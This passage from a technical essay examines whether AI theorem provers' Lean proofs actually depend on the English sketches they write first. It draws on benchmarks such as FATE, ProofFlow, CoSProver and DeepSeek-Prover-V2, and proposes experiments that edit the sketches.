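The difference in how strict the tests were matters more. DeepSeek's reward penalised a proof for leaving out even one planned `have`. The FATE graders asked whether the Lean contradicted the English, which is a much easier test to pass. If a model plans five lemmas, proves three of them and uses a tactic to cover the other two, its proof fails DeepSeek's test and very likely passes the graders'.

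The two findings also cover different sets of proofs. DeepSeek's observation covers proofs that the model generated in training, some of which Lean accepted and some of which it rejected. The FATE count covers almost entirely failed proofs. R1 solved no FATE-H problems in 64 attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved three, so Lean can have accepted at most three of the 39 graded proofs.

Neither report gives the rate at which checked proofs depart from their sketches, which is what a reader of a checked proof would want to know. That rate could be higher than the rate among failed proofs, because a model that abandons its sketch for a quick enumeration may get a proof that checks, while a model that transcribes its sketch line by line into bad Lean will fail at the first misnamed theorem. It could be lower if DeepSeek is right that keeping the planned lemmas improves accuracy, since proofs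 that keep them should then be more common among the successes.

Both models are also from the first half of 2025, and they wrote each proof without seeing an error message. The agents of 2026 may compile a proof hundreds of times, and each failure gives them a reason to depart from the plan, so FATE's figure of 3 in 39 is not a good guide to their behavior.

### Steps that disappear into a tactic

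A formal proof can omit steps of the sketch because Lean's automation makes them unnecessary, even if the model hasn't changed its plan. In *FormalMATH* (2025), a benchmark of several thousand formal problems, Yu, Peng and colleagues describe provers that try to replace a multi-step argument with a single call to `linarith` or to `aesop`, a general-purpose search tactic. When such a call works, the formal proof has no intermediate steps to compare with the sketch.

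Cabral and colleagues show a milder version, in which one `linarith` absorbs three steps of a written proof. A theorem from their benchmark is good for seeing how this happens. It says that if P(A) = 0.6 and P(B) = 0.7, then P(A ∩ B) ≥ 0.3. The written proof starts from P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A ∩ B) and notes that P(A ∪ B) is at most 1. It combines the two to get P(A) + P(B) − P(A ∩ B) ≤ 1, substitutes the numbers, simplifies to 1.3 − P(A ∩ B) ≤ 1, and rearranges. With the four probabilities as plain real numbers, Lean needs only this:

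```lean
example (pA pB pU pI : ℝ) (hA : pA = 6 / 10) (hB : pB = 7 / 10)
    (h1 : pU = pA + pB - pI) (h2 : pU ≤ 1) : pI ≥ 3 / 10 := by
  linarith
```

The formal proof includes the two starting facts as `h1` and `h2` but omits every step after them. By a strict standard, which requires a counterpart for each step, it doesn't correspond to the written proof. Few readers would mind, because the missing steps are routine algebra that anyone who knows what `linarith` does can guess.

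It's more serious when the formal proof leaves the main idea to a tactic. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* has an example from a school competition. The claim is that if natural numbers a, m and c add up to 12, then amc + am + mc + ac ≤ 112. The written proof uses the fact that (a + 1)(m + 1)(c + 1) equals the left-hand side plus 13. A product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so this product is at most 5 · 5 · 5 = 125, and the left-hand side is at most 125 − 13 = 112.

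The Lean proof observes that each number is at most 12 and then runs through the values:

```lean
  interval_cases a <;> interval_cases m <;> interval_cases c <;> simp_all
```

`interval_cases` makes a separate case for every value in a range. Three numbers with 13 possible values each give 2,197 combinations. Only 91 of them add up to 12, and `simp_all` checks the inequality in those and discards the rest. The sketch explains why the bound is 112, but the formal proof establishes it by checking every case, without using the factorisation or the reason why equal numbers are best.

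### Building the proof along a dependency graph

ProofFlow is designed to prevent this kind of drift. Its task is to translate a finished written proof into Lean, which is slightly different from a prover's task, but the same method could apply to a sketch that a prover wrote for itself.

A language model first turns the theorem and its proof into a graph. The nodes are the theorem's assumptions, the definitions, the intermediate claims and the conclusion, and an arrow runs from each node to those that rely on it. The program rejects graphs that contain circular reasoning or an intermediate claim that nothing else relies on. Another model then states each claim as a separate Lean lemma, with the nodes it directly relies on as hypotheses, and a prover tries to prove each lemma.

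This removes the shortcut in the sequence example. The lemma for a₅ = 17 receives only the premises that the written proof uses at that point, so the prover can't start again from the given value of a₃. The guarantee is limited, though, because the prover doesn't have to use every premise it receives. If a written proof shows that k(k + 1) is even by considering even and odd k, the prover can ignore the two cases and cite Mathlib, which already has the theorem. It can also use any tactics it likes inside each lemma, so the match with the written proof is only as detailed as the division into nodes.

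To grade translations, Cabral and colleagues define a *ProofScore*. For a proof with n steps, it is

ProofScore = (f₁c₁d₁ + f₂c₂d₂ + … + fₙcₙdₙ) / n

Here f is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the Lean claim preserves the meaning of the English step. The factor c is 1 if the step's Lean code compiles and 0 if it doesn't. The factor d is 1 if the step relies on the right premises and 0 if it doesn't. Because the three numbers are multiplied, a step that scores 0 on any of them contributes nothing.

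Their example of a proof that bypasses a claim, described earlier, shows how the score works. The theorem is that the square of an odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8. ProofFlow proved the factored form, in the third row below, directly from n = 2k + 1 instead of from the expanded form. The scores in the table are invented for illustration, as is the slight difference in meaning in the last step.

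| Step in the written proof | f | c | d | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2k + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| n² = 4k(k + 1) + 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| k(k + 1) = 2m for some m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| n² = 8m + 1, which leaves remainder 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

The total is 3.8 out of 5, or 0.76. If the third step had used the expanded form, the score would have been 0.96. Lean accepts the proof in either case.

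Cabral and colleagues compared four ways of translating proofs on 184 undergraduate theorems. The results below are for their stronger models, with up to five tries at each stage.

| Method | ProofScore | Proofs in which every step compiles |
|---|---|---|
| ProofFlow with the dependency graph | 0.545 | 37.5% |
| ProofFlow with all earlier steps available | 0.417 | 35.3% |
| Whole proof in one go | 0.123 | 14.1% |
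| One step at a time, as tactics | 0.072 | 0.5% |

The ranking is believable, but the scoring makes some of the gaps look larger than they are. When ProofFlow enforces the graph, Cabral and colleagues treat the premises as right by construction, so d is 1 at every step. Without the graph, a language model judges the premises, and steps can lose points. Some of the difference between 0.545 and 0.417 therefore follows from the definition of the score. The other large gap, between ProofFlow and proofs written in one go, arises because ProofFlow gets partial credit for each good step, while a proof written in one go gets a single score, which is zero if any line fails to compile. The last column is a fairer comparison of those two methods, where ProofFlow leads by 37.5% to 14.1%.

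The premises are also correct only in the sense that they match a graph a language model drew. People validated the benchmark's graphs by hand, but someone who runs ProofFlow on a new proof gets the model's graph without that check. If the model is wrong about which steps support which, ProofFlow will enforce the wrong dependencies.

### Planning the states in between

The Chain of States system, CoSProver, is designed to match the sketch and the formal proof at a finer level. The *state* at any point in a Lean proof consists of the hypotheses available and the goals still to prove. Written proofs rarely spell out these states, but a reader can usually infer them. For example, "It suffices to show B" means that the goal has changed to B.

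CoSProver turns a written proof into a sequence of Lean states, using a small language model trained for the task. It then looks for tactics that lead from each state to the next, first trying standard automation such as `nlinarith` and `omega`, then DeepSeek-R1 if that fails. It runs the tactics in Lean and compares the resulting state with the planned one.

In the best cases, this gives a close match. To prove that x⁵ is never equal to y² + 4 for integers x and y, the written proof lists the remainders that x⁵ can leave on division by 11, then those of y², then those of y² + 4, and shows that the first and last lists have nothing in common. The Lean proof passes through a state that contains the first list and another that adds the second, so these two claims have exact counterparts. The `omega` tactic then finishes the proof, and the third list and the comparison don't appear as separate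 steps.

CoSProver doesn't require the proof to reach every planned state. If R1 can't reach one even after seeing the error, the system drops the remaining states, changes the target to "proved" and asks R1 to finish the theorem from where it is. The system also always tries one chain with no intermediate states, and its retry prompt, described earlier, recommends enumeration over the written proof. These choices make sense for a system that has to solve as many problems as possible, but a successful run may not use the planned chain at all, so a reader can't assume that a proof from CoSProver follows the text it started with.

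When a written proof doesn't fit the Lean, CoSProver's developers sometimes have a model rewrite it in a "Lean-friendly" form, which spells out skipped steps and in some cases replaces the argument with one that Lean handles more easily. With the rewritten proofs, the full system solved 69.2% of the miniF2F test problems, compared with 62.1% when using the original proofs and a slightly smaller budget.

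Their example is a problem that asks for a proof that m + n ≥ 60 when m and n have greatest common divisor 6 and least common multiple 126. The original proof analysed the divisibility properties of m and n, with large gaps. The rewritten version assumes that the sum is below 60 and has Lean check all the pairs, none of which works. This describes the Lean proof accurately but doesn't explain where 60 comes from. A short argument explains it. The two numbers must be 6a and 6b, where a and b have no common factor above 1 and ab = 21. So a and b are either 1 and 21 or 3 and 7, and the smaller sum is 6 · (3 + 7) = 60.

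### Whether each lemma means what the sentence means

ProofFlow can control which premises a lemma uses, and CoSProver can check whether its tactics reached a planned state. Neither of these establishes that the Lean claim means the same as the English sentence, so a formal proof can match the sketch's structure perfectly while proving different claims.

Both teams use language models to judge whether the formal proof matches the written one. In ProofFlow, a model breaks the English step and the Lean lemma into parts and labels each part a perfect match, a minor inconsistency or a major one. One major inconsistency makes f zero. CoSProver's developers use GPT-4o to judge whether a chain of states agrees with the written proof, and a separate tool to check that the states are valid Lean. On the miniF2F test set, 58.6% of chains passed both checks with one try per problem, and 95.5% of problems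 had a passing chain with five tries. On a harder set of 100 problems, drawn mostly from Mathlib, the figures were 32% and 53%. GPT-4o both wrote the English proofs for this harder set and judged whether the chains agreed with them.

These judgements find many errors. In ProofFlow's best configuration, 93.9% of the formal claims compiled, but Cabral and colleagues attribute failures in 38.9% of all steps to the translation into Lean, mostly because the Lean didn't preserve the meaning. Only about 6% of the claims failed to compile, so roughly a third of all steps must have had a claim that was valid Lean but, according to the judge, meant something else.

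Sometimes the sentence in the sketch is ambiguous. In one proof in ProofFlow's benchmark, "we get" is followed by the equation (r√3/2)² + (r/2 − 1)² = 1, with r positive. The equation holds only when r = 1, so the author presumably meant it as a condition on r rather than a general identity. The wording allows both readings, so whoever formalises the sentence has to choose between a false claim about every positive r and a true one about a particular r. Lean can show that the first can't be proved, but it can't determine which one the author meant.

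In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) had people judge the meaning instead. LeanSide checks students' proofs in a linear algebra course. It divides a student's text into small statements and turns each assertion into its own Lean lemma. It tries to prove the lemma, then translates the Lean back into English so the student can see how the system interpreted the step. The model that does the back-translation never sees the student's text, so it can't make a wrong lemma look right by repeating the student's words.

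Two researchers who knew the course, with the instructor as referee, reviewed the proofs from 23 study sessions. They found that the system had distorted 18 of the 1,038 mathematically correct steps (2%) and 22 of the 117 incorrect steps (19%).

The gap arises partly because the system retries until its formal statement compiles. A student might leave out a transpose, for example, and so multiply two matrices whose dimensions don't fit. Lean can't express that product, so the statement doesn't compile, and the easiest way to get one that does is to put the transpose back. Twelve of the distortions arose like this, although the model was instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong. In other cases, the system turned a vague statement into a stronger claim than the student had made.

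The percentages don't transfer directly to AI sketches, because they come from student homework in one course, for which the researchers had prepared a library of helper lemmas. The cause of the distortions probably applies to AI sketches too. ProofFlow also sends Lean's error messages back to the model that writes the formal claims, and any system that retries until a statement compiles will tend to correct small mistakes in the steps it translates. The translation is then least reliable on incorrect steps, which readers most need to know about.

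People can catch many of these errors if they look. The students agreed with the experts on 87% of the faithful steps and 83% of the unfaithful ones. In three cases they missed a distorted step, usually because the system had marked it green and they were busy checking the steps it had flagged.

LeanSide also predicts what evidence each of the student's claims rests on and shows the student the prediction. Unlike ProofFlow, it doesn't restrict the prover to that evidence, so the prover can verify a step for a different reason from the student's. One student discovered that a verified equation was true only because both sides reduced to 0. Another found that the prover had justified a step with the final conclusion of the proof. Both learned this from the comments in the generated Lean code, which 20 of the 23 participants said gave them no extra information they needed.

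## Whether the prover depends on its sketch

Provers that write a sketch before the formal proof prove more theorems than provers that go straight to Lean, but it is much less clear whether the content of the sketch matters. The sketch could raise the benchmark score because it contains a good plan, or because generating thousands of words gives the model more computation before it writes any code.

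### With and without a chain of thought

The best comparison comes from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, because the same model works in two modes, with and without a sketch. Ren and colleagues ran both modes on the 244 miniF2F test problems. These are the results for the model with 671 billion parameters, with the standard deviation where they give one:

| Attempts per problem | Lean only | Sketch first | Difference |
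|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% ± 1.4 | 61.9% ± 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 32 | 73.8% ± 0.4 | 82.4% ± 0.6 | 8.6 |
| 1,024 | 76.7% ± 0.2 | 86.6% ± 0.3 | 9.9 |
| 8,192 | 78.3% | 88.9% | 10.6 |

With one attempt, the model proves about six more problems with a sketch than without, which is roughly how much results vary between runs. With 8,192 attempts, it proves 217 problems with a sketch and 191 without. The difference is larger on harder problems. With 1,024 attempts on PutnamBench, it solves 49 problems with a sketch and 16 without.

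(The smaller version of the model, with 7 billion parameters, shows a similar gain on miniF2F but the reverse on PutnamBench, with 11 problems solved with a sketch and 23 without. Those PutnamBench figures are unsafe, because a fault involving the tactic `apply?` let some incomplete proofs through.)

Sketches are expensive. An attempt takes 6,752 tokens on average with a sketch and 762 without, so it's fair to ask whether the model would do just as well by spending those tokens on more attempts. On miniF2F it doesn't. With sketches, 32 attempts use about 216,000 tokens per problem and prove 82.4% of the problems. Without them, 8,192 attempts use about 6.2 million tokens, 29 times as many, and prove only 78.3%. (For very small budgets, skipping the sketch may be the better deal. One attempt with a sketch costs as much as nine without, and nine attempts without one probably prove more than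 61.9%.)

The gap may grow with the number of attempts because different sketches lead the model to different arguments, while in Lean-only mode it keeps retrying the same few. If so, the proofs depend on the content of the sketches. But we can't conclude this from the scores, because the two modes also differ in other ways.

One difference is the amount of computation, because a language model does roughly the same amount of work for each token it writes. An extra 6,000 tokens therefore give it much more processing before the first line of Lean, and some of that processing could be useful whatever the words are. Lanham and colleagues tested for this in ordinary question answering by replacing chains of thought with dots, but the DeepSeek comparison has no such condition.

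The two modes were also trained differently. The model learned to write Lean without a sketch through *expert iteration*, in which it attempts problems, Lean checks its proofs, and the developers train it on the correct ones. The sketch mode started from the examples that paired DeepSeek-V3's reasoning with finished proofs, and then went through reinforcement learning. A fairer test would give the Lean-only mode the same amount of reinforcement learning.

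Finally, output from the Lean-only mode can also contain sketches. Ren and colleagues observe that the large model often puts short English comments in its code, even though the prompt doesn't ask for reasoning. Their printed example is a 1963 Olympiad problem, which asks for a proof that cos(π/7) − cos(2π/7) + cos(3π/7) = 1/2. One comment reads "use the quadratic equation to solve for the sum of cosines", but the next substantial claim is a cubic equation, 8c³ − 4c² − 4c + 1 = 0, where c is cos(π/7). The cubic is the right equation, since the double-angle and triple-angle formulas turn the theorem into it. So the plan is partly in comments and partly in a `have` statement. For many problems, comparing the two modes means comparing a long sketch with a very short one.

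### Giving the prover someone else's sketch

If the content of a sketch matters, a prover should do better with a good sketch than with a bad one. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, the pipeline solved almost the same share of problems with human drafts as with drafts from the largest Minerva model. Although the totals were similar, the choice of draft mattered for at least the 1959 Olympiad problem, which the pipeline solved only with a Minerva draft.

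Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *FormalMATH*, tested the effect of giving solutions to a prover that can also write its own text. They used two versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, one after supervised training only and one after further reinforcement learning. They compared three prompts on 425 problems with 3,200 attempts each. In the first prompt, they asked for Lean code. In the second, they also asked for an explanatory comment before each line. In the third, they asked for the same comments and supplied a solution in English.

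| Prompt | Supervised version | Reinforcement-learning version |
|---|---|---|
| Lean code only | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Comments and a supplied solution | 49.2% | 51.2% |
| Comments only | 50.6% | 51.7% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that human-written reasoning "introduces noise rather than clarity" in formal proving. These numbers only weakly support this conclusion. With the solution added, the supervised version proved about six fewer problems and the other version about two fewer. The paper also reports 50.35% for that other version in what appears to be the same code-only setting as the 49.8% here, so a difference of half a point could easily be noise. Both versions also did better with the supplied solution than with no English.

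The supplied solutions may be the bigger problem. Yu and colleagues print one for the claim that no integers x and y satisfy x³ + y⁴ = 7. It relies on the assertion that the remainders of x³ and y⁴ on division by 7 can never add up to 7 "modulo 7". But they do when x = y = 0, because both remainders are 0 and 7 also leaves remainder 0. The argument is therefore wrong, and remainders on division by 7 can't rule out integers that satisfy the equation.

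The model followed it anyway, and its failed Lean attempt works through remainders on division by 7. In the run without a supplied solution, the model chose 13 instead, which works. On division by 13, a cube leaves remainder 0, 1, 5, 8 or 12 and a fourth power leaves 0, 1, 3 or 9, so the sum of a cube and a fourth power never leaves remainder 7.

Yu and colleagues explain the failure differently. They regard the English argument as correct at a high level and suggest that it leaves out the case distinctions that Lean's tactics need. That may well be a common problem, but here no amount of detail would have rescued the argument. The example is better evidence that the prover depends on the text, because a bad sketch led it to attempt a bad proof. (It's only one example, and the runs also differ by chance.)

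Another solution in the paper's sample prompt is hardly better. The problem is to find a number that is a sum of 2,017 squares in at least 2,017 ways. The solution's argument that such a number exists is that there are a great many combinations, and it doesn't construct one. A prover that gets little help from this text might still benefit from a proper proof.

As further evidence that supplied text distracts the model, Yu and colleagues report that average perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model, rose from 1.93 to 5.07 when they added the solutions. This increase is hard to interpret because we would expect it if the calculation includes the solutions, which the model didn't write.

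Whether English helps may depend on what the model has learned to do with it. *MathCoPilot* (2026) reports that three general-purpose models solved more of a set of 21 FormalMATH problems when they wrote an English proof before the Lean. Gemini and GPT each solved three more, and Claude Opus solved four more. These are tiny numbers, and in some areas of mathematics the models solved nothing with either method. For one problem about an integral, all three found the right argument in English, but each left a `sorry` in the Lean.

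In *MathAdv*, English hints helped general-purpose models and hurt two specialised provers, which fits this pattern. General-purpose models are trained extensively to follow instructions and use the material in a prompt, whereas specialised provers are trained mostly on one format, a theorem in Lean followed by their own output. A hint might therefore hurt a specialised prover by making the prompt unfamiliar, even if the hint's mathematics is sound. One could test this by giving the Goedel provers an irrelevant hint of the same length and checking whether their scores fall as much.

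Another test changes the names used in the problem. The Natural Number Game is a tutorial in which players build up arithmetic in Lean from a few basic rules. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 kept its accuracy when the familiar names were replaced with meaningless ones, so it doesn't rely on recognisable theorem names, at least for simple arithmetic. But the test doesn't control which sketch the prover writes, so it doesn't measure whether the proof depends on that sketch.

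### Editing the sketch

A more direct test is to edit the sketch itself, as Lanham and colleagues did with ordinary chains of thought. Nobody seems to have published such a test on the sketches that a Lean prover writes for itself.

The closest work is *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, 2026). They asked seven models to translate a theorem and a proof from English into Lean. Four are specialised provers adapted to the task with new prompts: DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and two versions of Kimina-Prover. The others are Gemini 3.1 Pro, a prover fine-tuned with ProofBridge's method, and ProofFlow.

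Gui and colleagues took the miniF2F test problems and 500 problems from another collection of competition mathematics, and made two kinds of change to the English. In the first, a language model reworded the whole text, either freely or as numbered steps, without changing the mathematics. In the second, they edited a single detail by changing a number, reversing a symbol such as ≤, or deleting the reason for a step while keeping its conclusion. This gave 2,637 edited texts.

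Suppose the original proof contains the line "From 2x + 3 = 17 we get 2x = 14, so x = 7," and the edit changes 2x = 14 to 2x = 16. Gui and colleagues count the Lean code as faithful to the edited text if it contains `2 * x = 16`, and as reverted if it contains `2 * x = 14`. If it has neither, they set the case aside as unclear. When the edit deletes a reason instead, a faithful translation leaves the gap open, while a reverted one supplies the missing argument. A language model assigns the labels, and the code doesn't have to compile.

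The models mostly failed to follow the edits and often restored the original content. They also did better or worse depending on how the text was worded, even though the mathematics was the same. That is an awkward combination for anyone who hopes that the formal proof follows the content of the sketch, because changes that shouldn't matter affected the result and changes that should matter often didn't. (The reworded versions also changed the wording of the theorem, and some of the variation could come from mistakes in translating that.)

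A model that corrects an error in the sketch may still be using the English. A person who read "2x + 3 = 17, so 2x = 16" would probably also write 14, which can be worked out from the first equation, while still following the plan of subtracting 3 and dividing by 2. The model likewise has the rest of the text to work from. The edits test whether a proof depends on one detail, not whether it depends on the overall argument.

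Training also encourages provers to repair such mistakes. They learn from proofs that Lean accepted, which won't include one that copies 2x = 16 from the text. DeepSeek's early consistency reward did favour proofs that kept the planned `have` claims, but the main reward depended only on whether Lean accepted the proof, so a prover that copied every error in its sketch would lose reward each time. This helps explain why provers are poor at translating wrong proofs faithfully, though Gemini 3.1 Pro is not a specialised prover and the explanation may not apply to it.

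The results may also differ if the prover wrote the sketch itself. Its own sketch will usually be closer to what it would do anyway, so following it changes the prover's behavior less. A mistake in the sketch may also reflect something the model consistently gets wrong, and then it might repeat the mistake in Lean instead of correcting it.

### What a prover learns from its training text

Training should also affect how much a proof depends on the sketch. The developers choose examples in which English comes before Lean, and the model learns whatever connection the examples show between the two.

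A model wrote the English in Kimina-Prover's and Lean-STaR's training examples after the proof or the next tactic was known, so the English can't have influenced the proof it accompanies.

A prover trained on reasoning reconstructed from finished proofs may still depend on its own English sketches, perhaps more than one trained on genuine first drafts. A text written by someone who has seen the proof contains a lot of information about it, so a model learning to predict the proof benefits from reading the text closely. A genuine first draft, with its false starts, is often a worse guide to the final code. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require training the same model on each kind of text and then editing its sketches to see whether its proofs change.

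A prover trained on reconstructed reasoning learns to write as if the proof were already known. On a new theorem, it has no finished proof to work from, so it may produce a confident plan with little basis.

DeepSeek's examples have a different weakness, because the small prover filled in the lemmas without seeing DeepSeek-V3's English. A model trained on these examples can learn to take its `have` claims from the sketch, but the examples do much less to teach it to take the details of each lemma's proof from there. The consistency reward had a similar effect, since it did not depend on how the model proved the planned claims. If DeepSeek-Prover-V2 does depend on its sketches, it probably depends on them most for its main claims.

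Training on text may improve a model even when the text is irrelevant. Stechly, Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues found something like this in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They trained language models to find paths through mazes. Before giving the path, each model wrote a *trace*, a record of the steps taken by A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising position first. A program could check both the path and every step of the trace, which makes the setup a useful comparison for theorem proving, where a program checks only the final proof.

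Models trained on correct traces found more paths than models trained on paths alone, but they often wrote an invalid trace and then a correct path. Stechly and colleagues next trained models on traces that looked like proper searches but belonged to other mazes. These models performed about as well as those trained on correct traces, and sometimes better on unfamiliar types of maze.

Irrelevant traces can help a model with mazes, which means that a model can benefit from writing a trace without using its content. The same could be true of a sketch, so DeepSeek's ten-point gain on miniF2F doesn't prove that the prover follows its plan, though that is the most natural reading.

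But the experiment doesn't show that models with *correct* traces ignore them. A model trained on irrelevant traces has to learn to solve the maze without them, while one trained on correct traces could learn to use them and reach the same score. Wang, Alazali and Zhong's small arithmetic models differed in this way, using the intermediate expression after training on clean data and skipping it after training on enough errors. The maze models also started with no knowledge of language, while a prover starts from a model that can already read a mathematical argument. That probably makes it easier for the prover to use its sketch, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

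A prover's training includes some sketches that lead to the proof and others with errors that the Lean proof has to avoid, and Lean accepts a correct proof in either case. This could plausibly produce a model that takes the general approach from the sketch and recalculates the details, which would also fit what Gui and colleagues found with their edits. But nobody has measured how many of the sketches in a prover's training data are good or bad, so this is a guess.

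### Are writing the sketch and writing the Lean separate skills?

On FATE, the algebra benchmark, Jiang and colleagues concluded that the two stages of proving are "largely decoupled". This could sound like a claim that the formal proof doesn't depend on the sketch, but their evidence is a comparison of scores in English and in Lean. These are the results on the easier of the two new sets, FATE-H:

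| Model | Correct in English, one attempt | Proved in Lean, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39% | 3% |
| Kimina-Prover | 35% | 2% |

The model with the best English proofs had the worst results in Lean. On the harder set, R1 got 33% right in English and no other model got more than 9%, but none of them proved anything in Lean. Being good at one stage doesn't make a model good at the other. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend developing separate systems, one to find a proof in English and another to formalise it, but they say that confirming this idea was beyond the scope of their work. Hilbert divides the work in a similar way, between a general-purpose model and a specialised prover.

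Separate skills can still depend on each other within a single proof, just as a translation depends on the novel even though translating and writing novels are different skills. Jiang and colleagues describe the formal attempts as well aligned with the English before them. This could be because the Lean followed the sketch, or because the model produced the same standard proof twice, once in English and once in Lean. With at most three successes out of 100, the Lean scores are too low to show whether a correct sketch makes a correct formal proof more likely.

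Comparing prompts gives better evidence. When the researchers explicitly told R1 to work out the mathematics before writing the Lean proof, its accuracy hardly changed, presumably because it was already doing so. But when they didn't ask for a formal proof, R1's mathematics in English improved.

So the influence also runs the other way. The prospect of writing Lean changes the English, as it did when models discarded valid English proofs that didn't suit Lean. Neither result fits a strict reading of "decoupled". They suggest that a prover writes its sketch partly to suit the code it expects to write. This makes the two more likely to match, but it also makes a match weaker evidence that the code depends on the sketch.

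The English scores are also weak evidence that a correct formal proof doesn't require a correct sketch. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and R1 come from the same base model, but the prover's English proofs were much less accurate than R1's, and about as accurate as those of DeepSeek-V3, which had neither kind of specialised training. If a correct sketch were essential, rewarding correct formal proofs should also have improved the sketches, but it doesn't seem to have done so, at least in graduate algebra. This may be because the prover trained mostly on easier problems, where it could often find the Lean proof despite a mediocre sketch.

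(OpenAI's o3 was the only model that showed no English before its code. It matched the best score on FATE-H, with 3%. But o3 reasons in text that users can't see, so its output doesn't tell us whether it worked without a sketch.)

### The missing experiment

A good test of whether a prover depends on its own sketches would be simple. Researchers could have the prover write a sketch for the theorem that every square leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4, stop it before the first line of Lean, and save the text. They could then put different texts in the same place and have the prover write, say, 100 Lean proofs after each.

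| Text before the Lean | What the comparison with the original sketch tests |
|---|---|
| No text | Whether having a sketch helps at all |
| Dots of the same length | Whether the benefit is only extra computation |
| A sketch for a different theorem | Whether any mathematical prose would do |
| The first half of the sketch | Whether the later steps add anything |
| The same sketch in other words | Whether the wording matters |
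| The same sketch with one false step | Whether the Lean copies or repairs details |
| A correct sketch of another argument | Whether the sketch determines the argument in Lean |

The last comparison is the most informative, and it can't be made from the success rate alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 of the 100 proofs check after the even-and-odd sketch, and 95 check after a sketch that uses the four remainders. If 90 of the first group split n into even and odd, and only 10 of the second group do, the sketch largely determines the argument. If the numbers are 45 and 43, it has little influence. Someone would have to classify the proofs by their argument, which is easy for this theorem and harder for one with a 900-line proof.

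If a prover fails when its sketch is replaced with dots or a mismatched sketch, the cause may be the strange input rather than the loss of the sketch, because such text has rarely or never come before the prover's own code. Sketches from the prover's own earlier attempts at the same theorem avoid this problem. A prover may also respond to an inserted mistake by writing "Wait, no" before it continues, so the researchers have to decide whether to let it finish the sketch or force it to start the Lean.

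Part of the experiment needs no editing. When a prover attempts the same theorem many times from the same prompt, random sampling produces different sketches. Anything the model computes before writing the first word is the same in every attempt, because the prompt is the same. After that, differences between attempts can carry forward only through the text already written. So if attempts with a parity sketch usually end in a parity proof, and attempts with a remainder sketch usually end in a remainder proof, some difference between the texts must be responsible. That difference may not be the choice of argument, since the sketches will differ in other ways too. But this pattern would rule out the possibility that the model fixed the proof in advance and the sketch had no effect.

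Prover developers already have data of this kind, because a model attempts each theorem many times during reinforcement learning. We would learn more about whether a prover depends on its sketch from sorting the sketches and proofs for even a few hundred theorems by their main argument than from another comparison of scores with and without a chain of thought.

The experiment is harder to run on the strongest systems of 2026. Outsiders can't edit reasoning that a developer keeps hidden, so they need models with open weights or the developer's help. With agents, Lean's error messages also shape the proof. An agent that starts with a bad plan may recover after a few failed compilations and end up with the same proof as an agent that started with a good one. In that case, editing the first plan would change how long the agent takes but not the result. Researchers would also have to edit the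 agent's later plans, and compare both the finished proofs and the number of calls to Lean.

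## How a valid proof can follow a wrong sketch

If a prover doesn't need every detail of its sketch, a mistake in the sketch won't always stop it from finding a valid proof. Call a sketch right if every claim in it is true and every step follows, and wrong otherwise. There are then four combinations:

| | Lean accepts the proof | Lean rejects the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Right sketch | The sketch proves the theorem, though perhaps by a different argument from the Lean | The model had an argument but couldn't write it in Lean |
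| Wrong sketch | The Lean avoids the mistake | The mistake caused the failure, or the Lean would have failed anyway |

People who read the sketch of a checked proof see only cases from the first column. To estimate how many of those sketches are wrong, they also need to know how often right and wrong sketches lead to failed proofs.

### Right sketches with failed proofs

In 2025, models very often wrote a correct sketch but failed to produce a formal proof. On the FATE-H benchmark, experts judged between 35% and 71% of four models' sketches correct, but none of the models proved more than 3% of the problems in Lean, even with 64 attempts at each problem.

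Jiang and colleagues also gave some of the problems to PhD students and postdocs in algebra, who had two and a half hours for five problems. They solved 73% of the FATE-H problems and 21% of those from the harder set, FATE-X. DeepSeek-R1's English proofs were about as accurate as theirs on FATE-H and more accurate on FATE-X, but the model produced no valid Lean proof on either set.

Newer systems write much better Lean. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), an agent from ByteDance, solved 80% of FATE-H and 33% of FATE-X. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the best general-purpose model proved 33.5% of its graduate-level problems. Four systems have since completed Vals AI's ProofBench, which is at a similar level. But nobody seems to have graded the English of these newer systems as FATE's experts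 did, so the evidence comparing sketches with proofs still comes from 2025 models.

A correct sketch can still lead to a failed proof. For example, three 2026 models solved the integral problem in English but not in Lean. *MathCoPilot* attributes such failures partly to gaps in Lean's libraries and to awkward formal statements.

A prover can also fail at any step of a correct sketch. *ProofGap* (2026) divides the written solutions of 3,015 exercises into 26,116 small steps, about nine per exercise, and states each one in Lean. On the first attempt, three provers with 7 or 8 billion parameters proved about 26% of the steps but about 2% of the exercises.

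An agent sometimes fails to prove a problem because it runs out of money. In *Lean Finder V2* (2026), an agent could spend up to one dollar on each FATE-H problem. A full run of 100 problems cost between 90 and 98 dollars, so the agent must have come close to the limit on most of them. With a larger budget, it could well have proved some of the problems it failed.

For these reasons, a failed proof is weak evidence about the sketch. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calls the absence of a proof "a heterogeneous event, not a mathematical label". To recover from a failure, a system has to guess the cause. In *MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads each failed attempt and decides whether the error is in the mathematics or the Lean code. In one competition problem, the first solution arrived at π⁷ where the correct expression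 was π⁶. Changing the Lean code could not have fixed that, so the system solved the problem again.

### How the Lean avoids the mistake

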